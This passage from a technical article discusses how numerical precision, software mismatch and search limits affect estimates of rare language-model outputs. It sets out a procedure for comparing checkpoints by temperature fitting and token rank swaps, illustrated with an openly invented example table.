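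A gap of 22 points is far too wide to rule out a one-in-a-million response. Ruling one out requires resolving all but a millionth of the total probability, and the search reaches the tail last because it always expands the most probable branch. The responses in these tests were at most 32 tokens long, and the number of branches grows quickly with length. The bounds apply only to sampling at a temperature of 1.

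Searching for unacceptable responses first can help estimate the probability of rare ones. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, use the model's internal activations to explore the branches most likely to become harmful. This gives a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of harm that can be useful even when that probability is extremely small. But Wadhwa and colleagues note that a lower bound can show that a model is unsafe but not that it is safe.

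### Numerical noise in the tail

Even exact scoring is only as accurate as the probabilities the software returns. Some interfaces return only the most probable tokens at each step. With a list of 20, the tester knows that every other token is no more probable than the 20th, but not how the others rank. If a token drops off the list after training, it may have become less probable, or other tokens may have become more probable.

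Rounding is a problem even with full access. Much of the software for running language models uses bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with two to three significant digits. It has only 256 values from 4 up to 16. If 50,000 unlikely tokens have logits in that range, nearly 200 tokens share each value on average. The order of the tokens within each group is lost, and converting the logits to a more precise format afterwards cannot restore it.

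An error in a logit also causes a larger relative change in probability for rare tokens than for common ones. Raising a token's logit by 0.1 raises its probability by about 10% if the token is rare, but by only 0.1% if its probability was 0.99. *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (2025) concludes that the tail is inherently vulnerable to numerical differences between the software that samples responses during reinforcement learning and the software that computes the updates. It also reports a systematic bias for the rare tokens that get sampled. Selection would produce such a bias, because a rare token is more likely to be drawn when the sampling software assigns it too high a probability.

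Most of these differences are small, but a few are very large. *LongCat-Next* (2026), a report on a multimodal model, describes tokens that had a probability above 0.4 in the sampling software but as little as 0.01 in the training software. For the other tokens in the same responses, the average difference was around 0.001. Even that average could hide large relative errors for rare tokens, because a difference of 0.001 can separate a probability of 0.0001 from one of 0.0011.

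*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) isolates the effect of software by loading identical weights into two common programs, Hugging Face Transformers and vLLM, both using bfloat16. It compares their logits at 6,000 positions per model and finds heavy-tailed differences, meaning that extreme differences are much more common than under a bell curve. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some parts of the network, the largest differences are associated with tokens going through different parts in the two programs. A tester who ran the base model in one program and the trained model in the other could mistake these differences for effects of training.

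Even tiny errors in log-probability change the ranks of tokens far down the tail. If 50,000 tokens are spread evenly over a range of 10 in log-probability, neighbours are 0.0002 apart, so an error of 0.02 moves a token by about 100 places.

### Comparing two checkpoints

A procedure for comparing a model before and after training follows from the order test and the stricter check on log-probability gaps:

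1. Choose several thousand prefixes that neither checkpoint wrote, including any contexts where a particular rare output matters. Feed the same tokens to both checkpoints.
2. Save the log-probability of every token in the vocabulary, using the same software, batches and highest practical precision for both. For 10,000 positions and a vocabulary of 150,000, this takes about 6 gigabytes per checkpoint at 32-bit precision. Run each checkpoint again with different batches to measure the noise.
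3. Find the temperature T at which the old distribution p comes closest to the new distribution q. Minimising the forward KL from q to p_T gives the condition Σ q(v) log p(v) = Σ p_T(v) log p(v). Fit one temperature for all positions, then one for each position, to see whether training sharpened some contexts more than others.
4. Count the pairs of tokens that changed order, ignoring pairs whose gap before or after training is within the noise. Because the noise is heavy-tailed, set the threshold from a high percentile of the differences between repeated runs, not from their average. Report the results separately for different ranges of old probability, such as 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶.

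The table applies this to the five-token example, with invented probabilities after training. The best-fitting temperature is 0.51.

| Token | Before | After | Before, at T = 0.51 | After ÷ fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.829 | 0.824 | 1.01 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.144 | 0.147 | 0.98 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.022 | 0.024 | 0.90 |
| D | 0.04 | 0.001 | 0.0040 | 0.25 |
| E | 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.00026 | 15 |

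The KL divergence between the new distribution and the fitted one is only about 0.009 nats, so by that measure a lower temperature explains the change almost perfectly. But D and E have swapped ranks. Token E is 15 times as probable as the fitted temperature predicts, even though its probability fell, as it would in a shrinking tail.

A swap rules out token-level temperature but not a power distribution over whole responses, so the tester should also score whole responses. The tester needs a few hundred responses to the same prompt, some right and some wrong, with a wide range of probabilities, and plots each response's log-probability after training against its log-probability before. If training produced a power distribution, the points lie on one line whose slope is the power. If training reached the ideal optimum for a right-or-wrong reward, the points lie on two parallel lines with a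 slope of 1, and the line for right answers is higher by 1/β. Numerical errors add up over a long response, so the tester must again use the repeated runs to set the noise threshold. Neither account explains scatter beyond that threshold.
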